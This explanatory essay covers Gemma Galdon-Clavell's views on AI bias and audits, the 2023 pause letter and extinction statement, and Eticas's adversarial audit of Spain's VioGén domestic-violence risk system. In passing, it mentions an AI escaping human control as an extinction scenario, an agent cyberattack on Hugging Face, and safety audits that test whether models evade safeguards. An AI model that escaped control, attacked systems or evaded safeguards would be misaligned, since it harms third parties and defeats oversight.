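# Gemma Galdon-Clavell on the 2023 AI pause letter and warnings of extinction

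## Galdon-Clavell, the pause letter and the extinction statement

Gemma Galdon-Clavell is a Spanish policy analyst who comments on artificial intelligence (AI) in Spanish and European media. She founded Eticas, a Barcelona organisation that audits algorithms. An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of an automated system's input data, how it works, and its effects on different groups of people. Eticas was about eleven years old in the spring of 2023, when two public appeals made the dangers of future AI headline news. In March the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months (the pause letter). In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (the extinction statement).

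Some researchers who study the AI already in use objected to this. Their reaction gave rise to the argument, roughly, that warnings of doom serve the industry, because they advertise its products as immensely powerful, and that they draw regulators away from discrimination, error and opacity in systems people already live with. Galdon-Clavell examines such systems for a living.

### Galdon-Clavell and Eticas

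Galdon-Clavell came to AI from the study of security and cities, with no background in computer science. She was born in 1976 in Mataró, up the coast from Barcelona, according to the Barcelona city council magazine Barcelona Metròpolis. The Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *Speaker of the Inauguration* describes her as a policy analyst by training, with a master's degree in policy management and a doctorate on surveillance, security and urban policy, both from that university. She finished the doctorate in early 2012, according to *Gemma Galdon Clavell*, a speaker profile from re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society. She also directed a security policy programme at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, and had earlier worked for the United Nations' training institute and the Catalan Institute for Public Security.

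Galdon-Clavell told Dawson (2026), in an interview in *From Audit to Insurance*, that hardly anyone outside the security field worried about the ethics of such technology when she started. Biometric identification and the mass collection of social media posts were spreading, and security bodies needed somebody who understood the law, public expectations and the technology. She left the university after her doctorate and founded Eticas in 2012. Eticas first worked on "big data", where the main worries were privacy and misuse, and she says its methods carried over fairly easily to predictive AI and later to generative AI.

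Two organisations now use the name Eticas. One, the Eticas Foundation, is a non-profit that investigates AI together with the communities it affects. Its *Investigating AI Where It Actually Lives* lists, among other decisions, who receives police protection, who qualifies for benefits and what a passenger pays for a ride. The foundation specialises in adversarial audits, which auditors carry out from outside, without the cooperation of the system's owner. According to its *About us*, which lists Galdon-Clavell as president of the board, campaigners then use the results in publicity or in court.

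Galdon-Clavell is chief executive of Eticas.ai, a company backed by venture capital. It works for firms and public bodies that build or use AI, and sells both audits and software. Mozilla's profile of her describes ITACA, an Eticas platform that automatically monitors a system's effects. Another product, listed in a catalogue of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development as *Eticas Bias*, compares how a model treats privileged and underprivileged groups. Dawson's firm, Armilla, insures companies against AI failures and is a business partner of Eticas.

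Sources appear to conflict on when Eticas's non-profit began. The Foundation says Eticas added "a non-profit venture" in 2023, but Barcelona Metròpolis was already describing Galdon-Clavell in April 2019 as head of an Eticas Foundation and founder of a separate company, Eticas Research and Consulting. The 2023 date may refer to a relaunch, since Eticas expanded to the United States that year. More important for the argument, she has a commercial interest in rules that require audits. That does not make her wrong about the need for them, but it is relevant when discussing who gains from which warning.

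### What the pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March 2023, though the press took it up a week later. It called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released earlier that month. In training, a developer runs huge quantities of data through a model to give it its abilities, before any customer sees it. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree on a pause quickly.

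This was a narrower request than many of the headlines suggested. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not mean to stop other AI research or the use of systems already on the market. It answered the objection that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant by saying that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. Such a pause would have left every credit-scoring program and benefits algorithm of March 2023 running as before. Only the letter's policy proposals might have helped the people harmed by such systems.

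The institute's main reason was competition. It described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It asked readers about machine-made propaganda and the automation of jobs, which were already starting to happen. It also asked about more distant risks, including nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace people, and the loss of control of civilization. The institute added that "unelected tech leaders" should not settle such matters. It cited OpenAI's statement that independent review before training future systems might at some point be important, and said that point had come.

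Then came the proposals, meant to go ahead alongside the pause:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large stocks of computing power
- watermarking and similar methods, to help people tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- a "robust auditing and certification ecosystem"
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical research on AI safety
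- well-resourced institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

The letter mentions auditing in one other place. The institute wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Those protocols concern only advanced AI, but the items on liability and on auditing and certification have no such limit. On paper, the letter therefore contained a request for the service that Eticas provides.

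Staff of the institute wrote the text in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others, and the remaining signatories learned of it only when asked to sign. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March. The institute counted 27,565 on 5 May 2023 and later 31,810. The early figures are unreliable. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, reported over 30,000 signatories on 31 March, more than the official count five weeks later. The institute may have removed some names in between, since it admitted that somebody had shared the letter before the embargo ended and that people had maliciously added false names.

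Bengio and Russell signed, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The institute's list of prominent signatories also includes three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the chief executive of Stability AI, a developer of image generators. It does not include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, the firms most directly concerned.

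The laboratories did not pause and went on to train and release models far stronger than GPT-4. No government imposed a moratorium. In 2025 the institute went further and published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. It has more than 134,000 signatures.

### The extinction statement

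In its statement of 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety wrote that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories besides the best-known names.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gave the most prominence to Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and to "leaders of the major AI labs". The lab leaders' support was a clear difference from the March letter. The signatories listed under the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

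Signing the sentence also required much less of them. It did not call for a pause, a regulator or liability, and a company could sign it without changing anything it did. The center kept it short because, it wrote, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks while so many other risks were under discussion, and it wanted experts who shared the concern to see how many they were. Critics of the industry explained the executives' signatures differently, and their case rests more on the May statement than on the March letter.

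### Three terms in the dispute

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. One example is the risk that an AI system nobody could switch off would escape human control and kill everyone or rule them permanently.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. A longtermist donor might prioritise preventing an engineered pandemic that has a small chance of killing everyone over treating malaria patients today, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Critics usually use the term for a more extreme view. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* describes longtermists as people who would secure humanity's survival "by whatever means necessary" and are motivated chiefly by the hope of colonising space. Some longtermists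 do hope for that, but the definition does not require it.

Present harms are damage done by AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, wrong decisions and decisions that nobody can explain. For example, a bank's software might reject applicants from poor districts more often than their finances warrant, and give no reason. *Eticas Foundation* (2023), a profile of Galdon-Clavell from Arizona State University, identifies credit checks and face recognition as two everyday settings where hidden bias appears.

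Fear of extinction doesn't depend on longtermism, though people in this quarrel often treat the two as one thing. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, which is reason enough to fear it even for someone who gives no thought to the distant future. Longtermism makes a difference when the chance of catastrophe is small or remote, because the number of future people at stake can then outweigh a definite harm to people today.

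### Why critics read the letter as longtermist

The charge came within days, from people whom the institute had cited in support of its letter. The first reference in the letter's notes is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Its listed authors, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They wrote that the harms of AI "are real and present" and come from the acts of people and corporations. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quoted, they called the Future of Life Institute "a longtermist organization" and tied it to a vision of enhanced posthumans, settlements in space and trillions of digital people.

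The institute's stated aims support part of this. In *Our mission*, the Future of Life Institute undertakes to steer technology away from "extreme large-scale risks" and to reduce "existential risk". In *About us*, it writes of benefits for "all the people who have yet to be born" and of technologies that might push humanity to the brink of extinction. One would expect a longtermist body to combine concern for unborn generations with a focus on extinction. The letter's notes are similar evidence, since they cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a paper by Joe Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk.

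Neither statement of aims, however, mentions posthumans or trillions of digital beings, and neither contains the word "longtermism". The institute also names people alive today among those it wants to benefit, and lists climate change and nuclear war among its concerns. Its aims also don't establish what the thousands of signatories believed, since nearly all of them did not help write the text.

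In its FAQs, the institute answered "Absolutely not" when asked whether it was unconcerned about present harms. It named discrimination, misinformation, the concentration of economic power and environmental damage, among others. It said that it had supported rules against such harms, and that the two sets of problems were not mutually exclusive. The letter covers propaganda, lost jobs and runaway machines, but not cases like the applicant turned down by the bank's software, and it never uses the words "discrimination" or "bias". Those words appear in the FAQs and the newsletter, both dated 31 March, when the criticism was already public.

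In the spring of 2023, the European Union was still negotiating the AI Act, its planned general law on AI. Akhil noted a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology firms were lobbying to keep general-purpose AI, meaning models such as GPT-4 that serve many uses, out of the Act. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, had argued that developers and users of such models should meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

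## What Galdon-Clavell argues, and which critics argue the same

Galdon-Clavell has argued for years that organisations rely on badly made AI systems that nobody checks. It is less clear whether she also thinks talk of extinction distracts from them. She doesn't mention the pause letter or the extinction statement in her 2024 essay on bias, her October 2024 interview with Mozilla, or a later interview with the foundation Catalunya Europa, and no direct comment by her on either text has been found. She makes only some of the argument against doom warnings, and the rest comes from other critics.

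### Her complaint before the letter

Galdon-Clavell made the same complaint about quality before the letter. At a seminar on algorithms and gender in September 2021, she objected to "algoritmos muy sencillos para ámbitos muy complejos" (very simple algorithms for very complex fields), according to La Marea's *Hasta qué punto necesitamos o queremos usar algoritmos para cambiar el mundo* (2021). She said a system that measures how efficiently supermarket staff work can't do the same job in a court or a school. She blamed governments as well as firms, saying that the technology industry had enjoyed an exemption from accountability that no other industry gets, and that public bodies had failed to control it, partly out of "vagancia" (laziness). Eticas was working on a leaflet for algorithms, like the one in a box of medicine.

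A year later she told Renaissance Numérique's *Actors’ views* (2022) that current AI systems were like cars without seatbelts or brakes. She called herself "a firm believer that AI has a lot of positive things to bring" but was frustrated by "how badly we are doing it". She wanted every AI system to pass an audit, with published results, before anyone could sell it, though she saw audits as only one part of the regulation needed.

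She also explained that regulators were failing because they often lacked the tools and money to oversee these systems. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, already required organisations to justify automated systems and assess their impact, but in practice they didn't. "We already have strict oversight," she said. "It's just not being implemented." She said this in 2022, six months before the pause letter, so later doom warnings can't have caused the neglect she described, though they may have prolonged it.

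### What she has said since

El País published Ricardo de Querol's interview with Galdon-Clavell on 11 December 2023 under a headline calling AI "de muy mala calidad" (of very poor quality). In a video for Euronews' *The Big Question* in February 2024, she advised businesses to think hard about whether AI was the best solution to their problem, and to pay for audits to avoid unfair, biased and inefficient results.

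Galdon-Clavell makes her argument most fully in *AI’s dark secret*, an essay that had appeared by October 2024. She writes that AI systems find patterns in large amounts of data and reproduce them, and that a pattern is by definition something common. A hiring system looks for applicants who resemble the employer's best current staff. An applicant with an uncommon name or a gap in her career resembles them less, so the system ranks her lower, however good she is. On this account, bias is "not a bug in AI systems. It's a feature." It can disadvantage anyone, including a patient from the ethnic majority who has an unusual combination of symptoms.

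Galdon-Clavell does not argue against AI in the essay, but asks that nobody deploy tools that fail to protect outliers. She compares bias to gravity, which aircraft makers must overcome to have a plane at all. She warns that AI without protection for outliers threatens to wipe out decades of progress towards fair and democratic societies, and writes that discrimination has historically paved the road to authoritarianism. So she does not object to alarm as such, but the catastrophe she fears is political and gradual, and starts with software already in use.

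She has a personal reason for the worry. At an awards ceremony in Dublin, covered in Mozilla's *At the Rise25 Awards, the future of AI is ethical* (2024), she said that her mother was 14 when she was born and that she herself had serious behavioural problems as a child. A school that had entered those facts into an AI system would have decided not to invest in her.

Two later remarks come closest to the dispute about extinction, and it is easy to read too much into both. In Mozilla's *The AI problem we can’t ignore* (2024), she called bias "probably the most dangerous technical challenge in AI". She was ranking it only among technical challenges, and she didn't say which others she was comparing it with. In the introduction, Mozilla goes further and paraphrases her as arguing that bias and fairness are the biggest threats of AI.

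The other remark is in Catalunya Europa's *8M*, a set of interviews for International Women's Day that followed the European Union's AI legislation of 2024. Asked about pornographic deepfakes, Galdon-Clavell said, "Sometimes we talk about very abstract things and lose sight of what can already ..." She meant that the companies behind such tools can already identify the users who abuse them. Out of context, the remark sounds like a complaint about people who worry about extinction.

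The notes to an undated ITSPmagazine podcast, *A conversation with Gemma Galdon Clavell, founder and CEO of Eticas*, list safeguards for large language models among the topics, along with the legality of ChatGPT and other systems that scrape data from the internet, so her interests extend to the kind of model the pause letter was about. Another undated podcast, Audible's *Gemma Galdon Clavell PhD on Why Unaudited AI is Bad AI*, is about hiring and has a chapter headed "Not letting the robots develop a mind of their own without human oversight". That heading is the closest any of this material comes to the fear of losing control expressed in the letter, and the host may well have worded it.

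### The argument in four steps

The argument that critics make against doom warnings runs roughly as follows:

1. The people who warn of doom gain from doing so.
2. Their warnings draw regulators' attention away from AI already in use.
3. AI already in use does documented harm.
4. Regulators should therefore deal with that harm first.

Galdon-Clavell says outright that AI now in use does harm, and the affected decisions she lists include mortgages, bail and accusations of plagiarism. Her calls for audits and her ranking of bias come close to the conclusion that regulators should put work on extinction second, but she doesn't say this. Other people make the claims about gain and distraction.

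These critics have different gains in mind. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". The Spanish magazine Ethic covered a press briefing by Science Media Centre Spain in September 2026, and the headline of Villarreal (2026), *Distracción, 'marketing' y cero responsabilidades*, sums up the experts' view as distraction, marketing and no responsibility. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, presents the view of Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", that the companies ought to face liability under existing laws and are instead attempting "a ploy for regulatory capture", in which firms shape the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. A company might want free advertising, escape from blame and friendly rules all at once, but evidence that a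 frightening statement helped sales would not show who drafted a law, so each accusation needs its own evidence.

A warning could be true even if the people giving it were proven to gain from it, just as Galdon-Clavell could be right about audits despite her commercial interest in them. But a financial interest does justify asking people who don't share it for their opinion.

In the Catalunya Europa interview, Galdon-Clavell attributes regulators' neglect of present harms to incentives. Companies check for errors that their clients would notice, such as an algorithm that refuses credit to women, because those errors hurt the business. They have no reason to measure the slow exclusion of women or the erosion of democracy, and public administrations aren't measuring them either. She adds that the GDPR has produced "legal-compliance theatre", in which organisations write impact assessments and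 appoint officers while their algorithms continue to cause problems. If this is right, the main causes of the neglect would remain even if all talk of extinction ended, so the claim about distraction seems less important than it first appears.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the three steps alone. Someone could accept every documented case of discrimination and still think that even a small chance of extinction is more urgent. To show that present harms should come first, a critic must also argue that they are worse, more certain or easier to fix, and that regulators can't address both. The last point has some merit, since regulators have limited staff and budgets. But some measures would serve both purposes. Galdon-Clavell told Catalunya Europa that AI, like a new medicine, needs control during development, in trials before it reaches the market, and through monitoring afterwards.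 Those controls could apply to the most powerful models too.

A moratorium can address either present harms or future models. In September 2021, Michelle Bachelet, then the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for one to address present harms, a year and a half before the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause aimed at future models. La Marea reported that she wanted an urgent halt to the sale and use of AI systems, and a ban on those that broke international standards.

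### Is AI of poor quality?

"AI" in a newspaper headline can mean at least two kinds of technology. A welfare office, a police force or a personnel department typically uses a decision system, which takes a few facts about a person and returns a score or a category. Many such systems are simple statistical models trained on past records. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, are far larger and more complex, and people use them for anything from writing code to proving theorems. Galdon-Clavell's phrase about simple algorithms in complex fields fits decision systems but not frontier models.

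As a judgement on frontier models, "very poor quality" is out of date. Villarreal opens with two events everyone was talking about in September 2026: AI's resolution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations for fluid flow, and a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a machine-learning platform. The podcast notes on Audible paraphrase Galdon-Clavell as saying that AI "at its current stages" can't replace human thought. Whatever stage she meant, a system that settles a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for generations has replaced a good deal of human thought.

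The mathematics also gives reason to doubt the theory in her essay. If AI systems could only reproduce the most common patterns in their data, they could not help with a question whose answer was in nobody's data. Learning from patterns evidently allows more than repeating the average. Her conclusion about people can still hold, because unfair treatment has other sources. If a company used to pass over women for promotion, a hiring model that better predicts whom the company would have promoted will reproduce that bias more accurately.

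Advances in frontier AI change little by themselves for the person at the benefits office. A model that can do research mathematics doesn't improve the old scoring program that decides her claim, and replacing that program takes money and a decision by somebody in charge. The two technologies are also merging, as employers and public bodies use language models for the same decisions. The newer tools may be more accurate, but somebody has to measure whether they treat unusual applicants fairly.

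A more basic difficulty is that "poor quality" needs a comparison. At the 2021 seminar Ricardo Baeza, a professor at Pompeu Fabra University and a member of the Spanish government's AI council, agreed that there are many practical obstacles to unbiased algorithms. But human decisions suffer from noise as well as bias. Two judges may give different sentences for the same offence, and one judge may be harsher after a bad night's sleep. Baeza cited a US study which found that an algorithm was more biased than judges but fairer overall, because it was consistent. He said using it could have cut crime by 25 per cent or sent fewer people to prison.

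The engineer Margarita Padilla, speaking at the same event, cared more about whether a person can contest the result. A judge who brings up a victim's miniskirt in a rape case has given a terrible reason, but people can attack it, which may lead to a change in the law. If a machine refuses someone a mortgage without explanation, that person has nothing to argue against. Padilla's point holds even if Baeza is right about accuracy, and I think it supports Galdon-Clavell's complaint more strongly, since better models don't automatically produce better reasons.

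### Where the critics differ

Like Galdon-Clavell, the "Stochastic Parrots" authors were concerned with present harms, but they also criticized the Future of Life Institute for its longtermism. Galdon-Clavell doesn't address longtermism in her essay or interviews, and her argument would be the same if all the pause letter's signatories cared only about people alive today.

Galdon-Clavell and the "Stochastic Parrots" authors differ in emphasis on corporate power. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors objected to the concentration of power in a few companies and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Galdon-Clavell treats companies more as badly supervised suppliers that will measure what they are made to measure. She does want firms that create deepfake tools to bear full responsibility for them, which brings her close to Gebru's demand for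 liability. But her main remedy is a compulsory audit, and large firms can absorb the cost of a new rule more easily than small ones. Someone as worried about regulatory capture as Gebru would also want to know who writes the audit standard.

The critics are not all one camp, as the philosopher Seth Lazar's case shows. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) lists him among the signatories of the pause letter. Two months later Lazar, the programmer Jeremy Howard and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published a sceptical reply to the extinction statement. They argued that the greatest danger comes from the people who control the technology, and they favoured institutions that would reduce existing risks and be ready for new ones. One can consistently want a pause in training because companies are moving too fast and still think that extinction is the wrong thing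 to organise policy around.

By 2026 some of the criticism had moved from the open letters to the AI companies. In *Expert Comment*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, note that these companies warn of existential risks from their own technology. They argue that the public, which funds and fuels that technology, should demand more than promises of economic growth. That demand makes sense whether or not the warnings are sincere.

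### What "AI safety" means in her case

Mozilla describes Galdon-Clavell as "a pioneer and global force in AI safety and auditing". This may surprise readers who know the phrase "AI safety" from the Center for AI Safety, which uses it mainly to mean preventing catastrophes, including extinction. Mozilla's profile lists "safe" with "explainable, fair and trustworthy" among the qualities that Eticas's software is supposed to ensure in a product, much as one would speak of safe cars or medicines. Galdon-Clavell uses the word the same way when she tells Mozilla that her work is to build "the seatbelts of AI".

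The two meanings overlap. An agent that attacks another company's platform is both a defective product and a small example of the loss of control that the pause letter warned about. A researcher worried about extinction and an auditor would both want to know why its makers hadn't caught the fault in testing.

Their methods differ when a failure can't be undone. Galdon-Clavell told Catalunya Europa that Eticas concentrates on auditing impact because developers often don't know what they should have done until a system reaches society. This is sensible for a benefits algorithm, because auditors can find the people it has wronged, and the office can correct the program and pay them what it owes. Extinction would leave no one to compensate and no chance to correct the system, so anyone who takes that risk seriously has to rely on the earlier stages of her medicine model, which are controls during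 development and trials before release.

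## The present harms and the case for audits

Systems already in use can also make mistakes that cannot be undone. When a woman reports a violent partner or former partner, Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that he will attack her again. If the estimate is too low, she may be killed before anyone can correct it. Galdon-Clavell directed an audit of VioGén, which Eticas published in March 2022. It shows what such audits can find and how far auditors can overreach.

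### How VioGén scores a woman's risk

VioGén, which Spain's Interior Ministry launched in 2007, covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes the version that police used at the time. When a woman files a complaint, an officer interviews her and marks each of 35 risk indicators as present or absent. Each indicator has a fixed weight, and the program adds up the weights of those present, using ordinary statistics and no machine learning.

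The developers published the thresholds for an earlier version, where the total could range from 0 to about 77. A total of up to 9.4 meant "unappreciated" risk, up to 21.9 low, up to 34.7 medium, up to 45.3 high, and anything above that extreme. Specific police protection starts at medium, so a woman needed more than 21.9 points to qualify for it. The developers found the weights by following 3,907 women who had reported violence in the autumn of 2015 and recording which of them were attacked again by the following April.

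Police repeat the assessment within 72 hours for a woman at extreme risk, within a week at high risk, every 30 days at medium risk and every 60 days at low risk. Since 2019 a second calculation has estimated the risk of homicide, and it triggers an alert to the judge and prosecutor. Officers can raise a score but not lower it. According to a 2014 thesis that Eticas cites, they left it unchanged in 95 per cent of cases.

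At the end of 2021, VioGén had 69,469 active cases. It rated 45 per cent of them as unappreciated risk, 42 per cent as low, and the rest, about one woman in eight, as medium or above (Eticas says one in seven).

### The audit from outside

Eticas first approached the ministry in 2018, five years before the 2023 warnings of extinction. It got a meeting only after a member of Congress intervened. It then offered a free, confidential audit, which the ministry never took up. In 2021, Eticas began an adversarial audit instead, with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of women who have survived domestic violence.

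They interviewed 31 women who had gone through VioGén and surveyed seven specialist lawyers. Fifteen of the women rated the experience as negative, ten as mixed and six as positive. More than 80 per cent described problems with the questionnaire. Many women answer it straight after an assault, and one had an anxiety attack during it and ended up in hospital. About a third never learned their score. A migrant woman said that police in one city refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country, a problem that changing VioGén's weights would not have fixed. Police in another city accepted her complaint, and VioGén rated her risk as high.

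Eticas took its statistics from public court records. It found 126 women who had reported violence and were later killed by partners or former partners between 2009 and 2019. Of these, 55 had received a protection order and 71 had not, and Eticas counted the 71 as cases that VioGén had missed. Among the victims with children, 48 of 100 had had protection, compared with 6 of 21 among those without. Eticas concluded that VioGén systematically gave women without children lower scores, and put the gap at 44 per cent.

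That conclusion is too strong. Judges grant protection orders, so the records don't show how VioGén scored any of these women, and Eticas itself acknowledges that the data reflect judges' decisions. The gap is 19 percentage points, and the 44 per cent figure comes from dividing that by the overall rate. The numbers are also so small that the gap would have vanished if judges had protected four more of the 21, and a gap this large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. A record of killings leaves out women whom protection saved, so the method makes the system look worse than it is.

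Eticas also writes that VioGén gives only as many "extreme" scores as the police have the resources to handle. The thesis it cites, by one of the system's developers, lists police resources as one of three criteria for setting the thresholds, so "medium risk" partly reflects how many officers Spain had when they were set. But a budget cut would not change anyone's score unless somebody moved the thresholds.

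Eticas did warn that its interviews were not representative, and it said the purpose of an outside audit was to raise the right questions. Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues, academics in Valencia, judged VioGén more favourably, concluding that it seems to work reasonably well. Most murdered women who had filed a complaint were at the two lowest levels, as are most women in the system. Killings rose from 0.01 per cent of cases at the lowest level to 0.32 per cent near the top, so the score does distinguish higher risk from lower.

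### The ministry's answer and VioGén 2

José Antonio Rodríguez González, the official responsible for VioGén, responded on 21 March 2022 in the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of Spain's parliament. He said universities, research centres and the ministry's specialists audited the system continuously. He dismissed a sample of 31, though he allowed that a larger one might give similar results. When a deputy asked how the algorithm worked, he gave a brief outline and said the details were too complex to go into. He also said the ministry had invited some of its critics to see the system, with "transparencia total" (total transparency).

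Ministry sources nevertheless confirmed refusing Eticas's requests for access, according to eldiario.es' *Victims denounce failures in VioGén, the algorithm against gender violence* (2022). They said the audit lacked academic rigour because it used only 31 interviews, when there had been more than five million risk assessments. This is a fair objection to the interviews, but it doesn't address the analysis of the 126 killings, which the ministry could have confirmed or refuted with the scores it held.

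The ministry has since replaced the system with VioGén 2, which came into use in October 2024, with a new police protocol due to follow on 1 July 2025 (Ministerio de Política Territorial, 2025). El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reports that the new model drops the "unappreciated" level, which Eticas and the lawyers it surveyed had criticised. The risk forms also have new indicators, and a police unit head quoted in Ministerio de Política Territorial (2025) said better calibration reduces the risk of error.

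Rodríguez González was already describing VioGén 2 to Congress in March 2022, which is a reason not to credit the audit with all this. None of the official accounts mentions the audit, though it may have influenced the decision to drop the lowest level. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), a New York Times report, says only that officials had faced questions about the system's effectiveness.

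### Error, discrimination and opacity

Critics of VioGén make several complaints, and each needs different evidence. The simplest is that it misjudges risk. Lobna Hemid reported her husband in January 2022, VioGén rated her risk as low, and he killed her weeks later. Many such deaths would prove a miscalculation, but one doesn't, because a woman correctly rated as low risk can still be killed.

False alarms are errors too. Martínez Garay and colleagues counted about 11,000 cases under the homicide alert at any one time, while about 16 women a year are killed after filing a complaint. The alert would identify at most 13 of them. If judges jailed every man it flagged, they would jail 846 men for each killing they prevented. The alert can therefore justify extra police protection but not prison.

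Discrimination here means that the errors fall more heavily on one group. Overall accuracy can hide this completely. Suppose, for example, that a system assesses 1,000 women, 100 of whom will suffer another attack.

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women assessed | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Will suffer another attack | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged as high risk | 72 | 8 | 80 |
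| Of these, missed | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| False alarms | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 92% | 94% |
| Share of attacks missed | 10% | 60% | 20% |

The system is right about 94 per cent of the women, and it is almost as accurate for group B as for group A. Yet it misses 60 per cent of the women in danger in group B and only 10 per cent in group A. The accuracy figures hide this difference because most women in both groups are not in danger, and not flagging them counts as a correct answer, so even a program that never flagged anyone would be 90 per cent accurate.

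It is unclear whether VioGén has a problem like this. Women born outside Spain are over-represented at its lowest risk levels. The ministry says this is because they report fewer new attacks after a first complaint. Martínez Garay and colleagues suspect that these women may suffer just as many attacks but go back to the police less often. Relative to population, killings of women who had already filed a complaint were five times as common among those born abroad. But killings of all women, with or without a complaint, were more than three times as common among those born abroad, so a large part of the difference has nothing to do with VioGén. Eticas found almost no gap by nationality in protection orders.

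Only the ministry's data could settle the question, so opacity matters even when a system works well. Opacity also affects the woman herself, because if she doesn't know that her score was low, she can't tell the officer what the questionnaire left out.

### What an audit checks

Eticas says that its internal audits, for which the system's owner hires it, cover inputs, the model, outputs and impacts. For a system like VioGén, that would mean roughly the following:

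1. Auditors establish what the system predicts and who suffers if it is wrong. VioGén predicts any new act of violence, so a good record on that may hide a poor one on homicide.
2. They check the inputs, for instance by comparing recorded interviews with the boxes that officers ticked.
3. They examine the model, including who chose the weights and thresholds and on what data.
4. They match old scores with what later happened, and count missed cases and false alarms separately for each group, as in the table.
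5. They watch how staff use the score, and how often and why they overrule it.
6. They follow up the people affected, recommend changes, and test again once the owner has made them.

An adversarial auditor has to find substitutes for most of this. In the VioGén case, the developers' own publications explained the model, interviews showed how officers filled in the form, and court records supplied some of the outcomes. The fourth step had no good substitute because nobody outside the ministry could match scores to outcomes, and Eticas's claims went furthest beyond its evidence there. An outside audit can still put pressure on a system's owner to open its files. In February 2023 the opposition Partido Popular called for an external audit in *Ana Vázquez insta al Gobierno a realizar una auditoría externa* (2023).

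### Objections to auditing

Galdon-Clavell told ABC News, the Australian broadcaster, that police were "just pressing enter" on VioGén's output 95 to 98 per cent of the time, so there was no meaningful human intervention. The figure alone can't show whether police sometimes agreed with the output after thinking about it. An audit can also become a formality if a system's owner chooses a narrow question, has an auditor answer it, and displays the certificate. Galdon-Clavell has complained of "legal-compliance theatre" under Europe's data protection law, and audits are open to the same problem.

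Money makes this more likely, because an auditor who depends on the owner for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Adversarial auditors avoid that, but they have their own incentive, since campaigners need striking results, and "44 per cent" is more striking than four women. Galdon-Clavell also told ABC News that VioGén's engineers had never seen any information on what happened to women after the system scored them. That is hard to reconcile with her own audit, which reports that the developers followed 3,907 women.

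Eticas also has a commercial interest in its audit's recommendation that the law require independent audits of systems like VioGén. As far as is known, Galdon-Clavell has not replied directly to this objection. In her favour, Eticas offered to examine VioGén for free, and it urged the ministry to commission an independent audit and publish the results, without asking to do it itself. However, its original offer was for a confidential audit, which might have improved the system without telling the public anything. A law could deal with much of the conflict of interest by having a regulator choose the auditor and publish the findings, with the system's owner paying a fixed fee.

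### Outside auditors for AI companies

In 2026 the companies that build the most powerful models made a political commitment to outside auditing. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September, and on 3 December they agreed deadlines with the White House's AI task force. By 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The accord carries no penalty for missing the deadline.

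Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January. The companies are therefore to hire auditors before they have settled what to audit against, which is an odd order. They will also be paying the auditors who examine them, a problem shared by Eticas's line of business.

An auditor of model safety would probably test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or evade its safeguards, and whether the company would notice. Much of that work can happen before release, without involving the public. A bias audit, by contrast, needs records of actual decisions about people, sorted by group, and those records belong to the police force, bank or employer that uses the system.

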